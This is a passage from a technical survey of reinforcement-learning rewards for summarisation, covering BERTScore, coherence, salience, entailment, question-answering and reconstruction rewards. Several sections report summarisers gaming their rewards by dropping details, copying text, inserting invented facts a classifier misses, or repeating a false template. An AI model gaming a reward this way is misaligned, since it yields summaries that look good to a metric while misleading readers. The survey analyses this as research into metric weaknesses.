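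Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, turned these similarities into a metric. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the vectors of the reference's words and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ those of the candidate's, all scaled to length 1. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_j \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_i \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

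The matching is greedy, so each word is paired with the most similar word in the other text, even if that word is already paired. Suppose the reference is "police arrested the suspect", the candidate is "officers detained him", and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | officers | detained | him |
|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| arrested | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
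| the | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| suspect | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Recall is the average of the highest number in each row, $(0.85 + 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.70)/4 = 0.73$. Precision is the average of the highest number in each column, $(0.85 + 0.90 + 0.70)/3 = 0.82$. $F$ is therefore 0.77, whereas ROUGE would be zero because the sentences share no words.

The metric is much less reliable when a single word reverses the meaning. "Police released the suspect" shares three of its four words with the reference. If we treat those as perfect matches, the sentence scores 0.80 even if "released" has a similarity of only 0.2 to "arrested", which is still higher than the accurate paraphrase's score.

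Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, but not on summaries. It agreed with human judgement better than existing metrics did. It agreed with human judgement only about as well as ROUGE-1 did on the news summaries that Liu and colleagues later studied.

### Training on BERTScore

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) replaces ROUGE-L with BERTScore's $F$ in the self-critical method that Paulus and colleagues had used. "Distributional semantics" is the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts in which it appears. The table shows the paper's results on CNN/DailyMail. The last column gives the percentage of five-word sequences in the summaries that were repeats.

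| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward | 60.11 | 33.89 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward and supervised loss | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.8% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L rewards | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.4% |
| BERTScore reward and supervised loss | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26.0% |
| BERTScore reward | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.0% |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore, but training on BERTScore raised ROUGE-L by 1.5 points. BERTScore also worked as a reward without a supervised loss to keep the text readable.

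Crowd workers then compared summaries of 500 randomly chosen items without seeing the references. On CNN/DailyMail, they compared the model trained on BERTScore alone with the model trained on ROUGE-L and the supervised loss. They rated the BERTScore model's summaries more relevant 48.7% of the time and less relevant 38.5% of the time. They rated them more fluent 54.0% of the time and less fluent 31.7% of the time. The BERTScore model scored two points lower on ROUGE-L.

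Some of that preference probably comes from how the experiment was set up. Li and colleagues switched off Paulus and colleagues' rule against repeated three-word sequences to see what training alone produced. The workers were therefore comparing the BERTScore model with a system in which two thirds of the five-word sequences were repeats, a fault that this simple rule removes.

Repetition cannot explain the results on a second dataset, where models wrote headlines for short news texts. The model trained on BERTScore and the supervised loss repeated more words than its ROUGE-L counterpart (20.2% against 11.6%), yet workers judged it the more fluent of the two twice as often as the less fluent. The study did not include the supervised model, so it shows that BERTScore was a better reward than ROUGE-L but not that either improved on supervised training alone.

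For one of the headlines, greedy matching barely penalised a repeated word. European finance ministers had urged Swedes to vote for adopting the euro, and the reference ended "vote yes to euro". A headline ending "yes to euro euro" scored 95.05, only 1.6 points less than the same headline without the repetition, because both copies of "euro" can pair with the one in the reference. "Yes to adopting euro", which is accurate and grammatical, scored 90.38.

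### Coherence

Even a perfect measure of similarity to the reference would not directly test whether an extract reads as continuous text. In *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Hu (2018) trained a separate network to judge whether one sentence follows naturally from another. Its output was the coherence reward for RNES, the extractor that learned more slowly than BanditSum in a later test.

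The coherence network needs no human labels because every article supplies examples. Given a sentence $A$, the sentence that really comes next, $B^+$, and another from nearby in the same article, $B^-$, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + \text{Coh}(A, B^-) - \text{Coh}(A, B^+)\big),$$

where Coh lies between −1 and 1. The loss is zero only when the true next sentence scores at least one point higher. On unseen articles, the network picked the true next sentence 71.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of its errors were not real errors, because the "next sentence" was a picture caption that had strayed into the text.

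The summariser's reward is a weighted sum of the three ROUGE scores plus $\lambda$ times the total coherence of neighbouring sentences in the extract. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or above, the policy learned to copy runs of consecutive sentences, which were naturally coherent but uninformative. At 0.005, the coherence reward fell to about zero. Wu and Hu chose 0.01.

Three volunteers compared extracts of 50 articles produced by RNES trained with and without the coherence reward. The published average ranks imply that they preferred the version with the reward 49% of the time and the version without it 21% of the time, with the rest tied. On coherence alone, the split was 33% to 9%. One extract from the version without the reward opened with "That's according to one researcher", with nothing for "that" to refer to. The version with the reward included the missing sentence, about the Nepal earthquake,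 before it.

The comparison is small but unusually well controlled, since the two systems differed only in their reward. Volunteers also found the coherent extracts slightly more informative, although these extracts scored 0.3 points lower on ROUGE-1.

### Important words and new words

ROUGE gives "the" as much weight as a name. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, weighted each word by its importance, which they estimated with a network trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. People had marked the answer to each question in the passage, and the network learned to predict the probability $\eta(w)$ that a word belongs to an answer. Their reward, ROUGESal, replaces the word counts in ROUGE-L with sums of these probabilities:

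$$P = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{match}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{summary}} \eta(w)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{match}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{reference}} \eta(w)}.$$

The reference is again "police arrested the suspect on Monday", this time with weights of 0.4 for "Monday", 0.2 each for "police" and "suspect", 0.1 for "arrested" and 0.05 each for "the" and "on". The true summary "police arrested the suspect" scores 0.71 instead of 0.80 because it leaves out the date. The false summary "the suspect arrested police on Monday" rises from 0.67 to 0.70. Weighting the words increases the penalty for omitting important ones, but not for reversing who arrested whom.

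On CNN/DailyMail, training on ROUGESal gave a ROUGE-1 score of 40.36, compared with 39.99 for training on ordinary ROUGE-L and 39.41 for the supervised model. Pasunuru and Bansal also reported that it raised the ROUGESal score from 43.1 to 46.6, which is expected because ROUGESal was the training reward. A more useful check was whether the summaries contained the names that Hermann and colleagues had blanked out of the highlights to make their reading test. The summaries contained 64.7% of these names after training on ROUGESal and 60.7% after training on ROUGE-L.

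Crowd workers rated summaries from a model trained with both ROUGESal and an entailment reward, which scores whether each summary sentence follows logically from the reference. They found these summaries more relevant than those from See and colleagues' supervised model for 55 of 100 articles and less relevant for 34. Nobody rated summaries from a model trained with ROUGESal alone, so the study doesn't show whether the salience weights contributed, or whether plain ROUGE-L would have done as well.

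Copying is another habit that ROUGE does nothing to discourage. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, rewarded new wording directly:

$$r_{\text{nov}} = \frac{\text{distinct three-word sequences that are not in the article}}{\text{distinct three-word sequences in the summary}} \times \frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of reference}}.$$

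The length ratio stops the policy from earning a high score with a few new words. The full reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times this novelty score. On validation data, adding the novelty score raised the proportion of three-word sequences that were new from 24% to 40% and lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.0 to 40.6. In the reference summaries, about 70% of three-word sequences are new.

The formula rewards errors as much as paraphrases, because a misreported fact is also new wording. Kryściński and colleagues found that even inserting random words into finished summaries raised the novelty figures. Their final system also used a separate language model to help with phrasing. Five people rated its summaries of 100 articles. It matched See and colleagues' model on relevance but scored lower on readability (6.35 out of 10 against 6.76). The experts in *SummEval* later ranked it last of 16 systems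 for coherence and consistency. No human study compared it with the same model trained without the novelty reward, so other parts of the system could have caused the low ratings, but there is no sign that the reward helped readers.

### Combining several rewards

A weighted sum requires someone to choose the weights, and Wu and Hu's experience shows that the useful range can be narrow. Pasunuru and Bansal avoided the choice by alternating the rewards, training the model on ROUGESal for one batch of articles and on entailment for the next. This removes the explicit weights, but a reward whose values vary more still has more influence, because two small alternating steps have roughly the same effect as one step along the sum of the two policy gradients. The researchers also had to tune the balance with the supervised loss differently for different rewards. Alternating gave a ROUGE-1 score of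 40.43, almost the same as ROUGESal alone.

In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) used four rewards from UniEval, a question-answering model that scores a summary's coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 0 to 1. When they simply added the scores, the fluency of summaries of American congressional bills (the BillSum dataset) fell from 0.864 to 0.465. The other three scores rose above 0.9, but the average of all four fell from 0.864 to 0.809. Training on the sum should have sacrificed fluency only if the total rose, so the training itself must have gone wrong.

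They tried two remedies. One uses only the lowest of the four scores as the reward, so training always works on the weakest quality. The other computes a separate gradient for each quality and removes the conflict between them. If gradients $g_p$ and $g_q$ point in opposing directions, meaning that $g_p \cdot g_q < 0$, it replaces $g_p$ with

$$g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q.$$

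For example, if $g_p = (1, 0)$ and $g_q = (-1, 1)$, the new $g_p$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which still improves the first quality and, to a first approximation, no longer harms the second. Both remedies raised the average UniEval score to 0.886, only slightly above the 0.878 reached by adding the four training losses instead of the four rewards.

Ryu and colleagues also hired three people with experience of government documents to rate summaries of ten bills. The average rating for including only important information rose from 3.81 for the supervised model to 4.36 with the lowest-score reward and 4.55 with the adjusted gradients. Ratings for accuracy and ease of understanding rose too, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.34 to 0.28. The new summaries were about half as long, which may account for much of the improvement, since one of the four questions was about conciseness.

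Computing and adjusting a gradient for each quality is expensive for a large language model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, proposed hypervolume optimisation, or HVO, which needs only one reward and one gradient. It works with GRPO and scores each summary relative to the others in its group. With the default settings, summary $i$ receives

$$r_i = \prod_k \Big( r_i^k - \min_j r_j^k + 0.1 \Big),$$

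where $r_i^k$ is its score for quality $k$ and the minimum is the lowest score in the group. Each factor is capped at 0.99. The product is the volume of a box whose sides are the summary's leads over the worst score for each quality, plus a small constant.

Multiplying the scores favours summaries whose leads are balanced across qualities. Suppose the reward covers only fluency and consistency, and 0.1 is added to each lead before multiplying. A summary that leads by 0.2 on fluency and by nothing on consistency gets $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, while one that leads by 0.1 on both gets $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. A plain sum would reward them equally.

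Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with the UniEval scores as rewards. The summaries from GRPO training became far too short with these scores alone, so they added a reward for compressing the document about as much as human summarisers do.

| Dataset and system | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, untrained | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
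| CNN/DailyMail, weighted sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| CNN/DailyMail, HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 | 0.967 | 0.840 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.921 |
| BillSum, untrained | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| BillSum, weighted sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| BillSum, HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| BillSum, GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.971 | 0.904 |

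HVO scored about 0.02 higher than the weighted sum on both datasets, so it is the better way to raise UniEval scores. It is unknown whether HVO produces better summaries, because every score in the table comes from UniEval, which also supplied the reward, and Song and colleagues collected no human ratings. Human ratings can disagree with the reward metric, as they did in the study by Paulus and colleagues, where the model trained only on ROUGE got the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest ratings from readers.

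The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker still. HVO's model was trained to raise its UniEval scores, and GPT-4 was not. The GPT-4 figures are also identical to those of Ryu and colleagues, who used a modified version of the CNN/DailyMail test set. If Song and colleagues reused those figures, the two models may not have summarised the same articles.

### Matching topics across several documents

A reward can avoid the reference altogether by comparing the summary with its sources. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* does this for sets of related documents. A language model lists ten topic phrases for each news article and five for the summary, and another model turns every phrase into a vector. If $M_{ij}$ is the similarity between article topic $i$ and summary topic $j$, then

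$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i M_{ij}.$$

These are BERTScore's formulas with phrases in place of words and an article in place of the reference. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, averaged over the articles. A second reward, $\exp(-|L - L^*|/L^*)$, favours summaries whose length $L$ is close to a target $L^*$. The researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation so that neither would dominate just because it varied more, then doubled the weight of the topic reward.

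Training a model with half a billion parameters this way raised ROUGE-1 on the Multi-News dataset from 27.2 to 39.6. Part of the gain came from controlling length, since a general-purpose reward model combined with the same length reward reached 33.1. Supervised training reached 43.2, but GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the topic-trained model's summaries to the supervised model's in 64 of 100 cases, and in 57 with the order reversed.

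People rated the topic phrases, but only two of the researchers assessed the summaries. They read 200 and found no excessive repetition of topic words. The reward can miss factual errors, because a summary can mention every topic and still get the facts about each one wrong.

### Learning what a good match is

BERTScore measures similarity with a model that was not trained on quality ratings. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a BERT-style model with 150 million parameters trained on about 19,000 rated answers to questions and instructions. It takes a reference and a new answer together as input and predicts the new answer's rating, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction.

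The researchers used PrefBERT, BERTScore and ROUGE-L as rewards for GRPO on three collections of long answers, none of them mainly summaries. They also trained plain supervised models on the same references. GPT-4 gave these average ratings, out of 5, to models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| Supervised | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
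| ROUGE-L reward | 2.66 | 1.98 | 3.04 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| PrefBERT reward | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

Training for similarity to the references made the model worse on all three collections, and how much worse depended on who wrote the references. The ELI5 references are casual answers by Reddit users, some of them wrong, and the model lost 1.4 points with imitation, 1.3 with the BERTScore reward and about 1 with the ROUGE-L reward. In Alpaca, an OpenAI language model wrote the references, and the model lost no more than 0.4 with any method. BERTScore recognises synonyms, but rewarding similarity to a poor answer still trains the model to produce something like it, however well the similarity is measured. The CNN/DailyMail references are editors' bullet points, which readers rate below the first three sentences of the article. Rewarding similarity to them could likewise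 harm a summariser that already writes better summaries.

PrefBERT compared answers with the same references, and the model trained on its scores improved. PrefBERT's own training examples included ratings, so it could learn that a good answer need not resemble the reference closely.

With a three-billion-parameter model, the ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards lowered GPT-4's ratings less and did not lower people's, but supervised training lowered both sharply. Four of the researchers scored answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The untrained model averaged 3.21, the supervised model 1.93, the BERTScore version 3.23, the ROUGE-L version 3.31 and the PrefBERT version 3.36. The PrefBERT figure is doubtful because its published averages for the three collections are all between 3.5 and 3.6, and an overall average cannot be lower than all of its parts.

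The human ratings also exposed a weakness in the GPT-4 ratings. Among the trained models, GPT-4 gave its highest score, 3.99, to one whose reward came from a larger, general-purpose reward model. The human raters gave the same trained model 2.55. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the model trained with PrefBERT.

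## Rewards that check a summary against its source

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with a reference, not with the source document, so they can reward a false summary. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still be false, for example if it says "the suspect arrested the police" where the reference says "the police arrested the suspect". The reference may also contain claims that the document doesn't support, and a summariser is then rewarded for making the same claims.

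Most reference summaries in XSum contain details that their documents don't support. The dataset's compilers used the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the remaining sentences as the document, so a name or an age that appears only in the opening sentence is missing from the document. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) had people check the reference summaries of 100 articles, and the raters judged that the article supported everything in the summary only 23.6% of the time. A policy trained on ROUGE with such references can raise its reward by guessing. By the earlier inequality for added words, if a summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 45, adding a word raises its expected score when the word has more than about a 23% chance of matching the reference, whether or not the document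 supports it.

### Entailment by the reference

One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. Researchers have collected large sets of text pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis, and had people label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on these pairs estimates the probability of entailment for a new pair.

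Pasunuru and Bansal used such a classifier for their Entail reward, with the reference summary as the premise. If the generated summary $y$ has sentences $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the reference is $y^*$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{Entail}} = \frac{|y|}{|y^*|} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} P(\text{entailed} \mid y^*, y_s),$$

where $|y|$ and $|y^*|$ are lengths in words. They reasoned that the article entails the reference, so it must also entail whatever the reference entails. They tried the article itself as the premise, but that worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from much shorter premises.

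Their reasoning fails when the reference contains unsupported claims, as most XSum references do. The reward also gives little credit to a true statement that the editor left out. It includes the length ratio because very short sentences get misleadingly high entailment scores, but the ratio has no upper limit. A summary of the right length with an average probability of 0.4 scores 0.4, while one that is 50% longer and averages 0.3 scores 0.45.

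Training on this reward raised the average entailment probability from 27.2% to 29.0%, compared with 28.2% for training on ROUGE-L alone. The METEOR score rose from 18.3 to 20.2, the highest of any model in the paper, perhaps because METEOR favours recall and the length ratio favours longer summaries. As with the salience reward, nobody rated summaries from a model trained on this reward alone.

### Entailment by the article

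Roit and colleagues used the article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Their classifier had 11 billion parameters, as did the largest summariser they trained. The summariser began as a supervised model, and reinforcement learning then needed only articles, not references. For word $t$ of a summary with $T$ words, counting the end marker, the reward is

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;+\; \alpha \log \frac{p_{\text{sup}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)},$$

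where $p_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model and $p_\theta$ the policy. The entailment reward arrives only with the end marker. The other term is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy makes a word more likely than the supervised model did.

The weight $\alpha$ determines how far the policy can move from the supervised model for a given improvement in entailment. Suppose the policy has doubled the supervised model's probability for a word. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that word reduces the reward by $0.1 \ln 2 = 0.07$. Raising the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9 adds $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.53$, enough to offset seven such words. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same improvement adds 0.47 and each word subtracts 0.14, so the improvement offsets only three.

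Three raters judged each summary of 100 XSum articles with yes-or-no questions and had to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with a margin of error of about five points. The filtered model was trained with supervision on only the 60% of references that the classifier judged entailed.

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Covers the important information | Concise | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) |
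|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – | – |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The policy with the weaker penalty lost 3.5 points of ROUGE-1, but raters found its summaries fully supported by the article twice as often as the supervised model's. They also preferred its choice of content, which the reward doesn't measure. Better accuracy probably explains some of that preference, because invented details take up space that important information from the article could fill. This is some of the best evidence that raising an automatic reward can produce summaries that people judge to be better.

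The classifier labelled 95% of this policy's summaries as entailed, but the raters labelled only 57% that way. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported, and 28 contained a small invented detail, such as a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier missed most of these additions, possibly because it used facts learned in training as well as the article. A policy gets no reward for removing errors that the classifier can't detect.

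### How a policy becomes more faithful

A summariser can satisfy an entailment classifier by copying a sentence from the article or by saying very little. Roit and colleagues found some of both. The proportion of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but copied passages stayed short. Omission was the larger effect, with summaries becoming shorter as the KL penalty weakened.

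To see what the policy was changing, the researchers followed 60 summaries for which the classifier's decision flipped during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, one summary said two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and a later version left out the suspected offence. In 13 others, the policy had used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

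These omissions seem to have helped XSum readers, but the same incentive can make summaries too short. Roit and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same settings. Summaries from the two larger models stayed roughly the same length, but the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

They also compared their method with Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, which was trained on human comparisons, using Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The classifier judged 99.4% of the entailment-trained summaries to be supported, compared with 94.6% of Stiennon and colleagues' and 94.1% of a supervised model's. This test favours the entailment-trained system because the same classifier supplied its reward. A separate measure based on question answering showed a smaller lead (77.6 against 74.2). No human raters assessed these summaries.

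### Questions made from the reference

Unlike an entailment reward, a reward based on question answering directly penalises omissions. If a summary contains the important information, a reader should be able to answer questions from it.

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, made fill-in-the-gap questions by removing a word from each sentence of the reference. From "the storm closed the airport in Denver", for example, they could remove the name "Denver", the main verb "closed", or the subject or object. Their summariser selects single words and phrases of up to five words from the article, and a second network tries to fill the gaps using only the selected text. With questions $q_k$, correct answers $a_k$ and up to ten questions per article, the reward is

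$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(a_k \mid y, q_k) + \lambda_1 r_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{length}}.$$

The overlap term is the proportion of the reference's words that the summary contains. The fluency term subtracts a point each time the system switches between selecting and skipping text, because otherwise it could pick out isolated answer words. The length term penalises selecting much more or less than 15% of the article.

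A question is useful only if the summary helps to answer it. The network filled 34.9% of main-verb gaps correctly when given no text, and only 44.9% when given the article words that appear in the reference. For names, its accuracy rose from 15.8% to 54.0%, so questions about names are a much better test of the summary.

In the human study, participants answered three such questions about each article with the selected words in bold. They got 62.3% right with the extracts trained on name questions, compared with 53.7% for the supervised version of the same system and 52.3% for See and colleagues' abstractive summaries. They got 87.3% right with the full reference summaries. But they rated the new extracts no more informative than See and colleagues' summaries, with both averaging 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for the supervised extracts and 4.23 for the references.

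The improvement was therefore clearest on the kind of question the system had been trained on. The study divided 80 articles evenly among the four kinds of summary, so differences between the articles may also have affected the results.

### Questions made from the source

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, removed the reference from the questions. They masked each name in the article to make a question, then had a BERT model trained on the SQuAD reading test look for the answer in the summary. They scored the result in two ways. The F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so "Merkel" scores 0.67 when the answer is "Angela Merkel". The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the questions:

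$$r_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid q_k, y).$$

Scialom and colleagues checked both scores against the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The confidence score had a correlation of 0.31 with relevance and 0.33 with readability, while ROUGE-L managed 0.18 and 0.13. They then used some of those ratings to fit the weights of a combined reward:

$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\, r_{\text{conf}} + 0.64\, r_{F1}.$$

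Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 new articles from CNN/DailyMail. For the last trained system below, half of the reinforcement learning used the test articles without their reference summaries. This is possible because the questions come from the article.

| Training | Readability | Relevance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.07 | 5.82 | 37.4 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 | 41.6 |
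| Combined reward, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 | 38.3 |
| Combined reward, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 | 37.9 |
| Fitted weights, with test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 | 38.0 |
| Published highlights | 7.27 | 7.40 | – |

Every version of the combined reward improved relevance, but none improved readability. Weighting the rewards equally, which gave ROUGE-L relatively more influence, lowered readability by more than a point. The ROUGE-L reward alone produced the highest ROUGE score but nearly unreadable text, as it had for Paulus and colleagues.

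Scialom and colleagues concluded that a better reward made the supervised loss unnecessary for keeping summaries readable, but their own settings suggest otherwise. They gave the supervised loss a weight of 0.5, about 300 times the 0.0016 that Paulus and colleagues had used. If the ROUGE-L model kept the older weight, some of the difference in readability came from the stronger supervised loss. They also trained no model on the question-answering scores alone, so the separate effect of those scores is unclear.

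A policy could exploit this reward by filling the summary with names. Every name in the article generates a question, even if it doesn't matter to the story, and a false statement lowers the reward only if it leads the question-answering model to a wrong answer. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) uses a broader test. Language models write multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions about a document, and another model answers them from the summary. Other models review the questions and debate whether to keep each objection. The questions can test relationships as well as names, though guessing will still get about half of the true-or-false questions right.

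### Filling in the source

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, skipped the questions and masked words in the article directly. Their program picks the 15 most distinctive words, those that are frequent in the article but rare in other news, and blanks out every occurrence. A BERT model then reads the summary and the masked article and fills in the blanks. If $\text{acc}(x, y)$ is the proportion it gets right with summary $y$, the reward is

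$$r(x,y) = 5\,\big[\text{acc}(x,y) - \text{acc}(x,\varnothing)\big] + \text{Fluency}(y).$$

Subtracting the accuracy achieved with an empty summary, about 33% on average, removes credit for words that the model could guess from the rest of the article. The fluency score is based on the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The summariser learned through self-critical training, without any human-written summaries.

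On its own, the coverage score rewards keywords in any order. In one of the paper's examples, about Chile's president cancelling two international summits, the ten-word version of the summariser wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", which scored 0.22 for coverage. The 24-word version began with the ungrammatical "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit" and scored 0.33.

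Laban and colleagues needed several guards to get usable summaries:

- They set a length limit, since longer summaries fill in more blanks.
- They froze the coverage and fluency models, because models that trained together could have learned to cooperate and cheat.
- They deducted 2 points for any repeated three-word sequence.
- They deducted 2 points if the summary ran to its length limit without an end marker, which usually meant an unfinished sentence.
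- They deducted 2 points if a word had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. One policy had learned to write "X talks with Y about the Z" for every article, often falsely.

These deductions were large compared with the final summaries' average score of about 2.6 points. After training, each deduction applied to at most 5% of summaries.

The reward does not forbid copying, and during the first two days of a ten-day run the policy learned to copy from the article, which produces fluent text and fills in blanks. It then learned to fit more keywords into the length limit, for example by merging sentences. The average copied passage in its final summaries was 7.8 words long, compared with 25.2 for See and colleagues' model and 4.2 for the published highlights.

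The policy scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1, less than two points below See and colleagues' supervised model, but it made more mistakes. Laban read 200 summaries from each system without knowing which had written them. He marked 24% of the Summary Loop's summaries as inaccurate and 18% as ungrammatical, compared with 11% and 7% for See and colleagues' model. One article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favour, but the summary said that couples were opting for them. A summary containing the word "religious" helps to fill in a blank in the article whether or not its claim is correct. The study did not ask readers which summaries they preferred.

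### Summaries for AI agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, applied reconstruction to a different kind of document, the record of an AI agent's actions and their results. This record grows long as the agent searches the web or fixes software, and rereading it at every step takes a lot of computation. SumOne, a two-billion-parameter model, replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

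During training, a program splits this older part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A frozen nine-billion-parameter model tries to regenerate the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text. A language model then judges the recall $r_i$ (how much of block $i$ it recovered) and the precision $p_i$ (how much of the regenerated text is correct). With $\Omega$ for the set of hidden blocks, the reward is

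$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $|S|$ is the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum allowed. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which worked best, using the whole allowance costs as much as losing five percentage points of both recall and precision. GRPO compared eight summaries of each record.

The researchers judged the summaries by whether an agent could still do its job using them. This check is more independent of the reward than another similarity score would be, because the reward never involved running the agent.

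| What the agent reads | Web search (F1) | Software tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| The agent's own summary | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Same small model, trained on a judge's score of the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Same small model, untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 |

SumOne cut the cost of a task by at least three quarters compared with using the full record. It also did better than the same model trained on a language model's direct quality score, with the same data and length penalty. Since only the reward differed, this result suggests that testing what a summary preserves gives a better reward than asking a language model to rate it overall.

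However, random masking treats all information as equally worth keeping, including tool output that the agent will never need. The summaries also lose a lot of detail. On a test of memory for past conversations, SumOne scored 0.47, against 0.43 for the untrained model and 0.77 for the full record. No one rated how well the summaries serve human readers, who may have more trouble than a language model with dense notes full of names and numbers.

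### Faithfulness and informativeness

Entailment rewards measure how much of the summary the source supports, which is similar to precision, while question-based and reconstruction rewards are more like recall because they measure how much of the source the summary preserves. A policy rewarded only for precision can increase its reward by leaving content out.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) first tried using metric scores directly as rewards, but the language models often lost their existing abilities unless both the model and the metric were large. This is consistent with the collapse of Roit and colleagues' smallest model. Ye and colleagues then generated pairs of similar summaries and scored both with an entailment metric and a metric of similarity to the source. They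 discarded the roughly 30% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained each model to prefer the higher-scoring summary.

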